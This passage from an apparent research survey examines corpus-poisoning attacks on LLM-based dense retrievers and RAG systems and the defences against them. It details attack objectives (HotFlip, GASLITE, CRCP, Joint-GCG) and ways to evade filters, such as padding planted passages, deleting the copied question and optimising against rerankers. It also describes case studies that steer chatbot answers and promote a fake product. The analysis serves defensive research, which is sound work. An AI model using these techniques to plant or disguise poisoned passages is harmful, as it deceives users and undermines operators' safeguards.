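*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* has the broadest test of newer models. It covers eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The other two are BGE-M3 and Contriever-MS, which is labeled Contriever in the paper. The GTE model in this test has 7 billion parameters and is not the much smaller GTE-ModernBERT.

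The attacker has the retriever's weights and a set of training queries of every kind. K-means divides these queries into 10 or 50 clusters, and the fast version of HotFlip generates one 50-token passage containing no message for each cluster. The table gives success at 20 on held-out queries, in percent, averaged over five random seeds. Each cell shows the results for 10 and 50 passages, in that order.

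| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| DIVER | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| Linq | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
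| GTE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The paper concludes that the strongest LLM-based retrievers have clear advantages over the older type. But the comparison group is small, and Contriever-MS is the only one of the eight retrievers that uses the dot product. The advantage over BGE-M3 alone is uneven, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed were more vulnerable than it was on MS MARCO with 50 passages. Linq looks almost immune on MS MARCO but fails on 44% of HotpotQA's questions, so a ranking from one dataset may not hold on another.

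### What predicts the differences

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* also looks for properties that predict these rates, leaving out Contriever-MS because its long vectors would distort the result. For each of the other seven models, it measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passages from each collection. On MS MARCO, this had a correlation of 0.91 with the attack's success. That fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's hypothesis, but three of the seven success rates with 50 passages lie between 6% and 10% and the other four are below 1%, so the correlation mostly reflects a split into two groups. The paper lists no significant correlation with poisoning for the other two datasets. Anisotropy was more consistently linked to the search quality that models lost when the query contained a harmless typo, with correlations of 0.92 on Natural Questions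 and 0.91 on MS MARCO.

Isotropy can also mean that a model uses all its dimensions about equally, which IsoScore measures. IsoScore correlated positively with poisoning success on all three datasets (0.65, 0.14 and 0.62), though never significantly. If equal use of dimensions protected against poisoning, the correlation should be negative. The spectral norm, which measures how strongly a model's layers can amplify a change in their input, did not reliably predict poisoning success, with correlations of 0.01, 0.39 and −0.04.

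Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally harder to attack. On HotpotQA with 50 passages, attack success fell from 25.1% on the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% on the 8-billion-parameter model. The trend was similar on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model resisted attack slightly better than the largest. Larger models may have safer embedding spaces, or HotFlip may just search them less well. These figures fit either explanation.

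Correlations across seven models can't show cause, so the paper also reports tests of two changes to the smallest Qwen3 model. The first added a training penalty on the average similarity between documents. On FiQA, the financial collection, this cut the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.14 and left search quality unchanged at an nDCG@10 of 35.5. The second let each token attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it, as GTE does. Neither change consistently improved robustness.

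This result does not test the geometric explanation, because the paper evaluated the penalised model on typos, synonyms, paraphrases and other changes to the query, and gives no poisoning result for either model. Ben-Tov and Sharif's proposal that training for isotropy might deter poisoning therefore remains untested. The calculation for E5 gives some reason to expect an effect. If all vectors share a component, removing it could leave the order of genuine passages much the same while taking away the middle of the cone, which lies close to every query. Running HotFlip or GASLITE on the penalised model would test the proposal directly.

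### From 0.3% to 43%

One attack's success is only a lower bound on the worst case, however much access the attacker has. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* instead describes its white-box setting as "the worst-case upper bound on attack effectiveness", because the attacker has full access and meets no defences.

Ben-Tov and Sharif got very different results on a smaller model from the same Qwen3 family. With ten GASLITE passages per concept, they reached the top ten for 43% of held-out queries on average. They describe Qwen3's vulnerability as comparable to that of the average older model, but only two of the nine older retrievers had lower success rates. Stella, the other LLM-based retriever they tested, had a success rate of 20%, lower than all nine. These two tests suggest that LLM-based retrievers are somewhat harder to attack, although both success rates are far above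 0.3%.

The two Qwen3 figures aren't like for like.

| | HotFlip test | GASLITE test | Which test the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target queries | every kind | one concept at a time | GASLITE |
| Search method | HotFlip | GASLITE | GASLITE |
| Optimised text | 50 tokens | 100 tokens after a fixed message | probably GASLITE |
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | 0.6 billion | probably GASLITE |
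| Passages | 50 | 10 per concept | HotFlip |
| Counted as success | top 20 | top 10 | HotFlip |
| Success on MS MARCO | 0.3% | 43% | |

The queries and the search method could explain most of the gap, even if model size had no effect. MiniLM alone shows a similar gap, from 38% for GASLITE on concept queries to 0.3% for Zhong and colleagues' version of HotFlip on all kinds of queries, so the lower figure does not show that MiniLM is safe.

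Model size may also matter, partly because it affects the search. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted a single known query, GASLITE's passages had an average similarity to it of 0.97 on E5 and MiniLM, 0.94 on Qwen3 and 0.92 on Stella. Similarity scores aren't strictly comparable between models, but the optimiser seems to have got less close to the query on the LLM-based ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that tuning GASLITE for larger models would raise its success.

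Separating the causes would require attacking both the small and the large Qwen3 model with both programs, against both kinds of queries and with triggers of both lengths. All 16 combinations would need the same number of passages and the same rule about carrying a message. The cut-off needs no extra runs, because a tester can check the top 10 and the top 20 in the same results. Changing one factor at a time would take fewer runs but could mislead, since the choice of program may matter more on the larger model.

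GTE's 0% in every cell needs a separate check, because the paper recommends GTE and ReasonIR to operators whose main worry is white-box poisoning. A tester could first aim the same HotFlip program at single known queries on GTE. GASLITE put a passage in the top ten for every known query on all 12 retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, so if HotFlip failed on these too, the likely cause would be the program. The tester could then run the reference attack on GTE. If that attack also succeeded on almost no queries, and concept attacks with a stronger optimiser failed too, there would be good reason to think that GTE's embedding space itself is hard to attack.

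## From the retriever to a working system

The tests so far end when a planted passage reaches the top of a retriever's results. In a deployed RAG system, other software first cuts the attacker's document into pieces, a second model may reorder the results, and a language model then writes an answer from them. If a passage has no effect unless the language model sees it, the chance of a successful attack on one question is

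$$\Pr(\text{steered answer}) = \Pr(\text{passage reaches the model})\times\Pr(\text{steered answer}\mid\text{passage reaches the model}).$$

A test on a bare retriever estimates the first factor for a passage that is neither split nor reranked, but gives no information about the second factor.

### Harry Potter in a chat application

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both factors on OpenWebUI, a popular application in which users chat with a language model about their own documents. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter novels and kept the default settings, which include MiniLM as the retriever. GPT-4o-mini was given the top three retrieved passages and wrote each answer. For the attack, they reused the ten Potter passages they had already built for MiniLM from MS MARCO's search queries, each of which opened with a negative description of Harry. They inserted all ten unchanged at random places in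 the first novel.

GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books present Harry and judged the tone of the answers. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked its judgements by hand. Without any planted text, no answer was negative. When they planted only the negative description, the retriever returned it for one question and no answer turned negative. With the GASLITE passages, the retriever returned at least one for 13 questions (65%), and seven answers (35%) turned negative. So when the retriever returned a planted passage, the answer seems to have taken on the attacker's tone about half the time.

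Twenty questions are enough to show that the attack works, but too few to estimate precisely how often. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 41% to 85% for retrieval and from 15% to 59% for negative answers. The questions also suited the message, because a passage that criticises Harry is relevant to a question about how he comes across. The passage would probably have less effect on a factual question, such as what his owl is called.

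The retrieval rate is higher than MiniLM's 38% average for concept queries on MS MARCO, even though only the top three results counted here. One likely reason is that there were fewer strong competing passages, since seven novels yield thousands of passages instead of millions, and a story seldom directly answers a question about its hero's character.

The passages worked in a collection they weren't built for, as expected, because the objective used to build them doesn't depend on the corpus. Adding or deleting documents changes the scores a planted passage has to beat, but not the passage's own scores. Switching to another retriever does change the passage's own scores, because the new model gives it a new vector.

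### An invented phone brand

The second case study tests the attack against many competing passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an absurd advertisement promoting the phone for deleting its owner's most important photos. A language model generated 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, such as which phone has the best battery. It also generated 200 passages promoting real brands, and some of these passages answered such questions directly. Ben-Tov and Sharif added the 200 passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO, used half of the questions to build ten attack passages for E5, and tested them on the other half.

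The table shows how often each brand appeared in the top ten for the held-out questions, in percent.

| Brand | Passages that mention it | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 114,900 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Pixel | 37,400 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Galaxy | 13,700 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Xiaomi | 212 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| OnePlus | 77 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Invented brand | 10 | 0.0 | 76.2 |

Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten, so the optimised triggers account for the whole rise. The invented brand became about as visible as the iPhone, though the iPhone's passage count is probably too high because it includes every passage containing the word "Apple", and some of those may be about fruit. The real brands lost little visibility, so most buyers would have seen the invented phone next to the real ones.

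This test goes beyond the eight concepts in the main experiment, where every query contained the concept's name. Shoppers wouldn't search for a made-up brand by name, so the attacker had to target a product category. But the same language model wrote the questions used to build the attack and those used to score it, and the two sets probably resemble each other more than either resembles what real shoppers type. The sample is again small. Half of the 150 queries is 75, but the published percentages match whole numbers of queries only if there were 80. With either count, sampling error is about ten points in each direction. The experiment also stops at the search results, without a second ranking step or a language model to answer from them.

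### Chunking and reranking

Most RAG systems split documents into chunks before embedding them. Chunking can weaken an attack by separating the attacker's message from the trigger that makes it rank highly, or by mixing planted text with its neighbours, which pulls the chunk's vector away from the target. In the OpenWebUI test, the attack still worked even though many of the planted passages shared a chunk with text from the novel.

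A reranker is a second model that rescores the retriever's top results. It usually reads the query and a passage together, so it can compare them word by word. This makes it more accurate on a short list but too slow to search a whole collection. An attacker who has optimised a passage only for vector similarity has no reason to expect the reranker to score it highly.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three existing attacks and one of their own in systems with and without chunking and reranking. In all four attacks, the attacker knows the question and wants a particular false answer. Across three datasets and six language models, the existing attacks produced that answer for 84% to 96% of questions when the system had only a retriever and a language model. Adding chunking and reranking reduced this to 12% to 37%. The table shows the results for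 Natural Questions with GPT-4o, in percent.

| Attack | Retriever and language model only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| CRCP (Nie and colleagues) | 92.8 | 92.2 |

CRCP, the new attack, builds chunking and reranking into its objective. A language model first drafts a passage that leads to the false answer. The program then splits the draft in several ways, scores the resulting chunks, and swaps tokens to increase

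$$\lambda_1 L_{ret} + \lambda_2 L_{rr} + \lambda_3 L_{coh} - \lambda_4 L_{boundary}.$$

The first two terms are the chunk's scores from the retriever and the reranker. The third is higher when all the words in the chunk relate to the query. The last measures how much the retriever's score changes when the cut moves by a random amount. The program subtracts this term so that the passage doesn't depend on one way of cutting. Each chunk should then contain enough of the question and the false answer to work alone. The attacker doesn't know the system's exact chunk size, but has public models of the same type as its retriever and reranker, or can at least obtain the reranker's scores.

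Without the reranker term, CRCP's success fell from 92.2% to 55.8%. Without the boundary term it fell to 61.3%, and without the coherence term to 43.4%. Nie and colleagues describe the reranker term as the most important, but removing the coherence term reduced success more. With the retriever term alone, success was 14.2%, close to the older attacks.

They attribute the older attacks' failure to chunking, which breaks up the text that made the document relevant. They divide the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity to the query. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP.

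The PoisonedRAG figure is puzzling. A black-box PoisonedRAG passage opens with the target question, which usually fits easily into 128 characters. If the first chunk starts where the passage starts, it should match the question better than the whole passage does, because it contains less other text. A reranker should also favour a fluent text that repeats the question and then answers it. A short chunk might well omit the false answer, which would explain why the language model doesn't give it, but wouldn't explain a loss of similarity. Until someone repeats the experiment, the size of the collapse and the amount of protection ordinary chunking gives are uncertain.

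The chunks were also small, and even the largest, at 512 characters, were shorter than DPR's 100-word passages. CRCP did worse with smaller chunks, succeeding on roughly 90% of questions with 512 characters and 80% to 86% with 128. In a variant called late chunking, the model processes the whole document before the software divides it, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With late chunking and 128 characters, CRCP succeeded on 70% to 77% of questions.

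Nie and colleagues didn't test GASLITE, and their results don't directly apply to it. GASLITE's trigger is mostly nonsense, which a reranker would probably score low. Its passages are also long enough that splitting them into small chunks could separate the message from the trigger. An attacker who expected these problems could add a reranker's score to the objective, as CRCP does, but the message and the trigger would still have to fit in one small chunk.

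### Correct answers in the same results

The language model reads the planted passage alongside genuine ones, which can outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues, whose test with added correct answers was described earlier, made a medium and a large expansion of each of five datasets. Results for the larger expansion and for a second attack, CorruptRAG-AK, show that retrieval accounts for only part of the drop in attack success. The table gives results for 100 target questions from Natural Questions, with the top five passages given to GPT-4o-mini. The retrieval score is an F1-score from 0 to 1 for finding the planted passages.

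| Collection | PoisonedRAG: retrieval score | PoisonedRAG: false answers | CorruptRAG-AK: retrieval score | CorruptRAG-AK: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 | 62% | 0.95 | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 0.48 | 11% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Large expansion | 0.19 | 3% | 0.17 | 20% |

On the medium expansion, the retriever found PoisonedRAG's passages slightly more often, yet CorruptRAG-AK produced over four times as many false answers. CorruptRAG-AK is designed to maximize the effect of each planted text, so a single one can override several correct passages. Two attacks with the same success at $k$ can therefore pose very different risks to a RAG system.

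Giving the language model more passages didn't help most attackers on the expanded collections, because the model received more correct passages along with more planted ones. On the standard version of Natural Questions, most attacks worked well however many passages the model received, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant. Of the ten language models that Zhang and colleagues tried, Claude resisted the planted passages markedly better than the rest.

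Some systems also rewrite the user's latest question before the search to include what the user said earlier in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the attacks less effective, which they attribute to passages that fitted only the original wording. A concept attack should suffer less from rewriting, since it has to work for many wordings, but most of the attacks in the benchmark target one known query. Attacks also did much worse against systems such as FLARE, which skip the search when the language model doesn't need it. Other complex designs, including ones that search several times, remained vulnerable to passages written for a simple system.

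The expanded collections are a favourable case for the operator, because there may be no correct texts about a little-known company's reputation, and nobody had written a reply to the invented phone brand's claims.

### One objective for the retriever and the language model

An attack that optimises ranking first and persuasion second may spoil one while improving the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Joint-GCG*, combine the two aims in one search. Their attacker has the weights of both models and plants one document per known query, and the program looks for a token sequence that minimises

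$$L = (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{retrieved}]\cdot L_{gen} + \alpha\cdot L_{ret}.$$

Here $L_{ret}$ is the negative cosine similarity between the document and the query, and $L_{gen}$ is the negative log probability that the language model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer. The bracket is 1 if the retriever returns the document and 0 otherwise, so $L_{gen}$ counts only when the language model receives the document.

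The weight $\alpha$ shifts during the search. The program takes the planted document's similarity minus that of the best genuine one, and divides it by the average gap between neighbouring results. With this ratio called $P$, the weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{P}}.$$

Suppose the best genuine document scores 0.86 and neighbouring results are 0.02 apart. If the planted document scores 0.82, then $P=-2$ and $\alpha$ is about 0.88, so the search works mainly on ranking. Once its score reaches 0.90, $\alpha$ drops to about 0.12 and the search works mainly on the answer.

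The retriever and the language model usually split text into different tokens, so their gradients don't correspond token by token. Joint-GCG learns a mapping between the two vocabularies, spreads the retriever's gradients over individual characters, and then averages them within each of the language model's tokens.

Wang and colleagues report success rates 5% higher on average than those of earlier methods, and at most 25% higher. The average gain is modest, given that the attacker needs the weights of a second model. To set $\alpha$, the attacker must also see the genuine search results, which Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker can't do. Wang and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because many RAG systems cite their sources, and they also test a version that uses an artificial corpus instead.

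In Nie and colleagues' tests on a system with chunking and a reranker, Joint-GCG did better than the other older attacks but still failed on most questions. Joint optimisation therefore helps only against the parts of the system that the attacker includes in the objective.

### Attackers without the weights

An attacker who can't obtain a retriever's weights may build passages for a public model and plant them in a system that uses another. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tests the simplest version of this attack by placing the HotFlip passages built for each of its eight retrievers, unchanged, in the corpora of the others. It describes this kind of transfer as "largely ineffective".

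HotFlip failed on most of these retrievers even with access to their weights, so there was little success to transfer. It did work on Contriever-MS, but probably because of that retriever's long vectors, which don't help on the other seven. The passages were also aimed at queries of every kind. The result therefore shows that a weak attack on a hard target transfers badly, but not how well a stronger attack on a single concept would transfer.

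The test also doesn't train a substitute model to imitate the target, as many black-box attacks do. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* omits this step because it takes a lot of compute for large models and because a poor substitute can mislead the tester.

Some attackers don't need transfer. Query stuffing requires no model, and the *TROPT* attack on OpenAI's model, described earlier, used only the vectors that any paying customer can get.

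### Hiding a document is a different goal

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with less information than in any of the attacks above, who has no access to the retriever, the corpus or the queries. The attacker also has a different goal, which is to stop retrievers from returning an existing document by editing it, as a Wikipedia contributor or someone replying in a forum thread could. Success at hiding a document is not evidence that the same attacker could promote one.

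The attack adds ten tokens to the end of the document and uses a public substitute model, Qwen1.5-4B, to help choose them. A language model first writes queries that the document might answer. The program then alternates between changing the added tokens to push the document away from the most similar query and changing the queries to bring them back towards the document. The document therefore has to move away from a group of possible queries, since the attacker doesn't know which one a user will type.

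Li, Cao and colleagues edited every relevant document in four collections and measured recall at 50, or how often the retriever still ranks these documents in its top 50. The table gives averages over the four collections, in percent.

| Retriever | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2 | 37.5 |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4 | 40.8 |
| SFR-Mistral | 42.8 | 40.5 |
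| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9 | 39.9 |
| Granite R2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3 | 32.9 |

The largest drop is on the retriever from the same family as the substitute model. The attack barely affected Qwen3, which comes from a later generation by the substitute's developer. With only one substitute model, this only hints that attacks transfer better between closely related models. The drops are small on most of the other retrievers, so most documents that ranked in the top 50 before the edit stayed there.

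The reverse attack, which tries to promote a document, is even weaker. Li, Cao and colleagues tried to promote one random document for all queries in the economics collection, and recall at 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They describe this as a doubled effect that needs refinement, but an attacker using this method would still fail almost every time.

Hiding a document is easier than promoting one because the attacker can move it away from its readers' queries in any of many directions. To promote a document, the attacker has to move it into one particular region, where it competes with the documents already there. Reranking also favors hiding, because a reranker can push a planted passage down but can't bring back a document that the retriever never passed on. Li, Cao and colleagues tested two retriever-reranker pairs, and the edits still lowered ranking quality in nearly every case.

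### Whether white-box tests are realistic

Li, Cao and colleagues argue that attacks requiring a model's weights aren't convincing as real-world threats because outsiders seldom have those weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif reply that the weights are often public. By their count, seven of the ten best retrievers on a leading benchmark in 2025 were open models. OpenWebUI and the search engine Meilisearch use open retrievers, and MiniLM appears in over 70,000 GitHub projects. Ben-Tov and Sharif add that weights can leak and that attackers may be able to reconstruct a model by querying it.

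An attacker would also need to know which public model a system uses. Default settings, such as OpenWebUI's, make that easy to guess. The attacker could also avoid relying on one guess by building ten passages on a concept for each of the nine retrievers in the main experiment and planting all 90. These would make up about 0.001% of MS MARCO, and building them would take roughly 80 hours on one GPU at the speed reported for GASLITE.

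The reply is weaker for attacks that also require the language model's weights. In the OpenWebUI test, the retriever was public, but the weights of GPT-4o-mini, which generated the answers, were not. Wang and colleagues point out that passages built with Joint-GCG also work on language models the attacker hasn't seen. The success rate on those models was at most 57%, so an operator with a closed model does gain some protection.

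Whether the attacker is realistic also matters less when the goal is to measure which attacks the retriever itself would allow, since that doesn't depend on today's attackers lacking the weights. A white-box result on a bare retriever is better suited to this than to predicting how often a particular company's chatbot will repeat a lie, which depends on the chunks, the reranker, the competing passages and the language model. Weak transfer can't replace a white-box measurement, because the direct-transfer test used passages that hadn't been optimised to work on more than one model. An attacker could instead optimise each passage against several public retrievers at once, and a low success rate for HotFlip passages is little evidence of how well that would work.

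## Testing defences against attackers who know them

A filter that drops any passage containing the user's question word for word is simple to build but easy to evade. Kumar and Sahaym tested one on passages from Zou and colleagues' *PoisonedRAG* attack, putting a copy of the target question at the start of each passage, as the attack's own code does. The filter caught all of the poisoned passages and removed only 2.5% of the genuine ones, and no published defence in the same test did better overall. When they deleted the copied question, the filter missed 88% of the poisoned passages.

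Testing a defence on existing attacks can always mislead, because the defence may react to a feature of those attacks that a real attacker could remove without weakening the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al.) therefore calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Attackers can learn what a filter detects by reading the paper that describes it.

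In terms of the worst-case problem set out at the start, a filter $F$ adds a constraint. Ignoring any genuine passages that the filter removes, the worst case becomes

$$V_k^F = \max_{A \text{ passes } F} \; \Pr_{q \sim D}\big[\, A \cap \text{Top-}k(q \mid P \cup A, R) \neq \emptyset \,\big].$$

Attacks that predate a defence were not designed to get past it, so their failure is weak evidence about the highest success rate an attacker could achieve. An adaptive attack searches among passages that can get past the defence. Its success rate is still only a lower bound on that maximum, so a poorly designed adaptive attack can make a weak defence look strong.

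### Filters on fluency

GASLITE's triggers are mostly nonsense, which a language model can detect. Perplexity measures how surprising a text $t$ of $n$ tokens is to such a model:

$$PPL(t) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

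A perplexity filter also needs a limit above which it removes passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif set it at the highest perplexity among genuine passages, so that the filter removes none of them. This is lenient, because one strange genuine passage, such as a list of part numbers, raises the limit for every attacker. But in a large collection, a stricter limit can remove many genuine passages. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of MS MARCO deletes 88,000 genuine passages to catch ten planted ones.

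Even the lenient filter stopped ordinary GASLITE passages when Ben-Tov and Sharif tried it on E5 with ten passages per concept. They then made three adaptive versions of the attack, including one that added perplexity to the objective and one that used a shorter trigger. All three kept most of their success after filtering because their perplexity fell within the range of genuine text. Testing only the ordinary attack would have made the filter look effective.

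Some attacks pass a fluency filter without any adaptation. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity for four attacks on known queries. Two use HotFlip to add optimised tokens to an existing document, one copies the query into the document, and one (AdvRAGgen) trains a language model to paraphrase the document until the retriever ranks it highly. The table gives the paper's perplexity figures on Natural Questions for all but the HotFlip version that spreads its tokens through the document.

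| Retriever | Unmodified text | HotFlip | Copied query | AdvRAGgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 143 | 989 | 119 | 74 |
| ANCE | 143 | 5,726 | 119 | 74 |
| GTE-large | 143 | 224 | 119 | 74 |
| Multilingual E5 | 143 | 113 | 119 | 74 |

A filter that rejects text above a perplexity limit cannot catch the last two attacks without also rejecting typical genuine text. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider the filter effective against gradient-based attacks, but on multilingual E5 the HotFlip text had lower perplexity than the unmodified text. The same was true of GTE-large on the financial collection, FiQA.

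The result can depend on who wrote the passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity filter missed all the *PoisonedRAG* passages that Zou and colleagues wrote for Natural Questions, with or without the copied question. It missed 6% of the medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from a template of the same attack.

### Filters on vector length

On dot-product retrievers, optimised passages tend to have unusually long vectors, so an operator can reject any passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one. Zhong and colleagues suggested this check in 2023.

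Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter based on vector length on Contriever-MS, where ten GASLITE passages reach the top ten for 99.9% of concept queries without a filter. The filter caught those passages. They then added a penalty for long vectors to the attack's objective. With the filter in place, the new passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks.

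Ben-Tov and Sharif count this as a bypass, but the filter lowered the attack's success rate by about 90 percentage points. At face value, Contriever-MS with a length filter is safer than any of the nine retrievers without one, since the lowest attack success rate among those was 26.5%.

The 9.6% may understate how well an attack could do against this filter. The reference attack, which skips the search for text, uses vectors longer than 99% of the genuine ones but presumably shorter than the longest, so the filter would let them through. On Contriever-MS, 100 such vectors reached the top ten for 62% of queries of all kinds, and queries about a single concept should be easier to reach. The filter therefore seems to leave plenty of room in the embedding space for an attack, and the low figure may mostly reflect how hard it was for this optimiser to find text that embeds there. Ben-Tov and Sharif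 expect that further tuning would improve the attack.

### The copied question in published evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations, at least eight of which use a copied question. In five others, the planted passages stood out because of their length or repetition. In one of these five, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the genuine ones exactly 100, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. Two more evaluations used passages with no copied question, and the published material doesn't make clear what the passages contained in the remaining six.

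Twelve of the 21 evaluations also do not report the false-positive rate (the share of genuine passages the filter removes) at the threshold the filter would use in practice. Without it, a low miss rate (the share of planted passages that get through) means little, because a filter that removed every passage would have a miss rate of zero.

Kumar and Sahaym measured how much the copied question matters by running ten defences on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. They used MiniLM as the retriever and 40 test questions per collection. For Natural Questions, they used the *PoisonedRAG* passages, once with the copied question and once without. The table gives results in percent.

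| Defence | Missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | Genuine passages removed, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the question | 0.0 | 88.2 | 2.5 / 2.3 |
| RAGuard | 19.1 | 76.3 | 6.5 / 6.1 |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8 | 98.9 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| RAGDefender | 4.5 | 17.2 | 2.5 / 11.7 |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 1.5 | 11.8 | 1.0 / 1.4 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 / 15.3 |
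| DRS | 85.4 | 93.0 | 15.4 / 16.4 |
| Perplexity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

RAGuard, which compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and checks the passage's similarity to the query, missed four times as many planted passages after the deletion. The deletion helped the attacker far more at this filter than it hurt them at the retrieval step, where 93% of the passages were still retrieved.

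TrustRAG and RAGDefender, which look for groups of similar passages, held up much better. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code of both, so re-implementation doesn't explain the result. On sets of ten candidates, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted passages with the question and 98.0% without it, and RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%.

*PoisonedRAG* also plants five similar passages per question, and deleting the question from those passages doesn't change that. Shafran and colleagues' attacker plants only one document per query. In a concept attack, each passage covers a different group of queries, so a filter that looks for similar passages may find only one or two planted passages in any one list of results. Kumar and Sahaym's attacks all target known questions, so they don't test this case.

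### How AUROC can hide a failure

Many detectors give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. A common measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Apart from ties, it equals the probability that a random planted passage gets a higher score than a random genuine one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(\text{score}(\text{planted}) > \text{score}(\text{genuine})\big).$$

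An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the filter's threshold, so it can stay high when the filter stops working. In this invented example, the filter removes passages that score above 0.5.

| | Genuine scores | Planted scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
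| Reworded attack | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The deployed filter still uses its old threshold and misses every instance of the reworded attack, though someone who knew about the attack could catch them all by lowering the threshold to 0.25.

In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, the planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, and their learned scorer caught all of them. When they padded the planted passages to a normal length with scrambled words, the retriever still returned 96% of them. The scorer's AUROC was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the padded passages at its deployed threshold. RAGuard had the same AUROC on the *PoisonedRAG* passages with the copied question, but missed 19.1% of them.

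A better threshold would have fixed part of the problem. With the threshold set to remove 5% of genuine passages, the scorer missed 32.1% of the padded ones. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped RAGuard much after the question was deleted, because it still missed 79.6% at a 5% false-positive rate. That failure did show up in its AUROC, which fell from 0.953 to 0.758.

Padding also raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 82.7% on the medical collection. The effect of each change depends on the collection. Deleting the question raised the learned scorer's miss rate by 1 percentage point on the medical collection and 42 on the financial one. Matching the length raised it by 98 points on the medical collection and 1 on the financial one. A tester who tried only one of these changes could have concluded that the scorer was robust.

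Kumar and Sahaym repeated the padding with real medical prose instead of scrambled words. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the planted passages, compared with none when the padding was scrambled. They withdrew this result as evidence about length because fluent padding also lowers a passage's perplexity. That is right if the aim is to identify which cue the filter uses. But the result still matters to an operator, because padded passages got past RAGuard while the retriever still returned 84% of them.

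The study uses collections far smaller than the millions of passages in the usual benchmarks, with one retriever and no reranker. Kumar and Sahaym generated the planted passages themselves in 15 of the 16 combinations of collection and attack. They also re-implemented seven of the published defences, including RAGuard, for which they found no public code. Mistakes in re-implementation can change the results greatly, as in an earlier draft, where an error in their version of DRS made it remove 94.5% of the genuine medical passages. The corrected version removes 3.5%. The two cues they measure predict failure less well for single defences than for whole collections, and the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

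### Splitting or masking the passage

RAGPart and RAGMask, the two defences from Pathmanathan and colleagues, act on the retriever and don't change the language model. RAGPart cuts each document into $N$ fragments, embeds them separately, and averages the vectors within each possible set of $k$ fragments. With $N=5$ and $k=3$, each document gets ten averaged vectors. The system runs ten searches, one for each set, and keeps the documents that appear most often. A fragment of an ordinary document usually has an embedding close to the whole document's, so averaging should do little harm to genuine text, but it dilutes an attacker's optimised tokens when they sit in one or two fragments.

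Pathmanathan and colleagues give a condition under which a majority of the searches stays clean. If $n$ fragments of a single planted document contain optimised text, the condition is

$$\binom{N}{k} - \binom{N-n}{k} - n\binom{N-n}{k-1} < \frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{k}.$$

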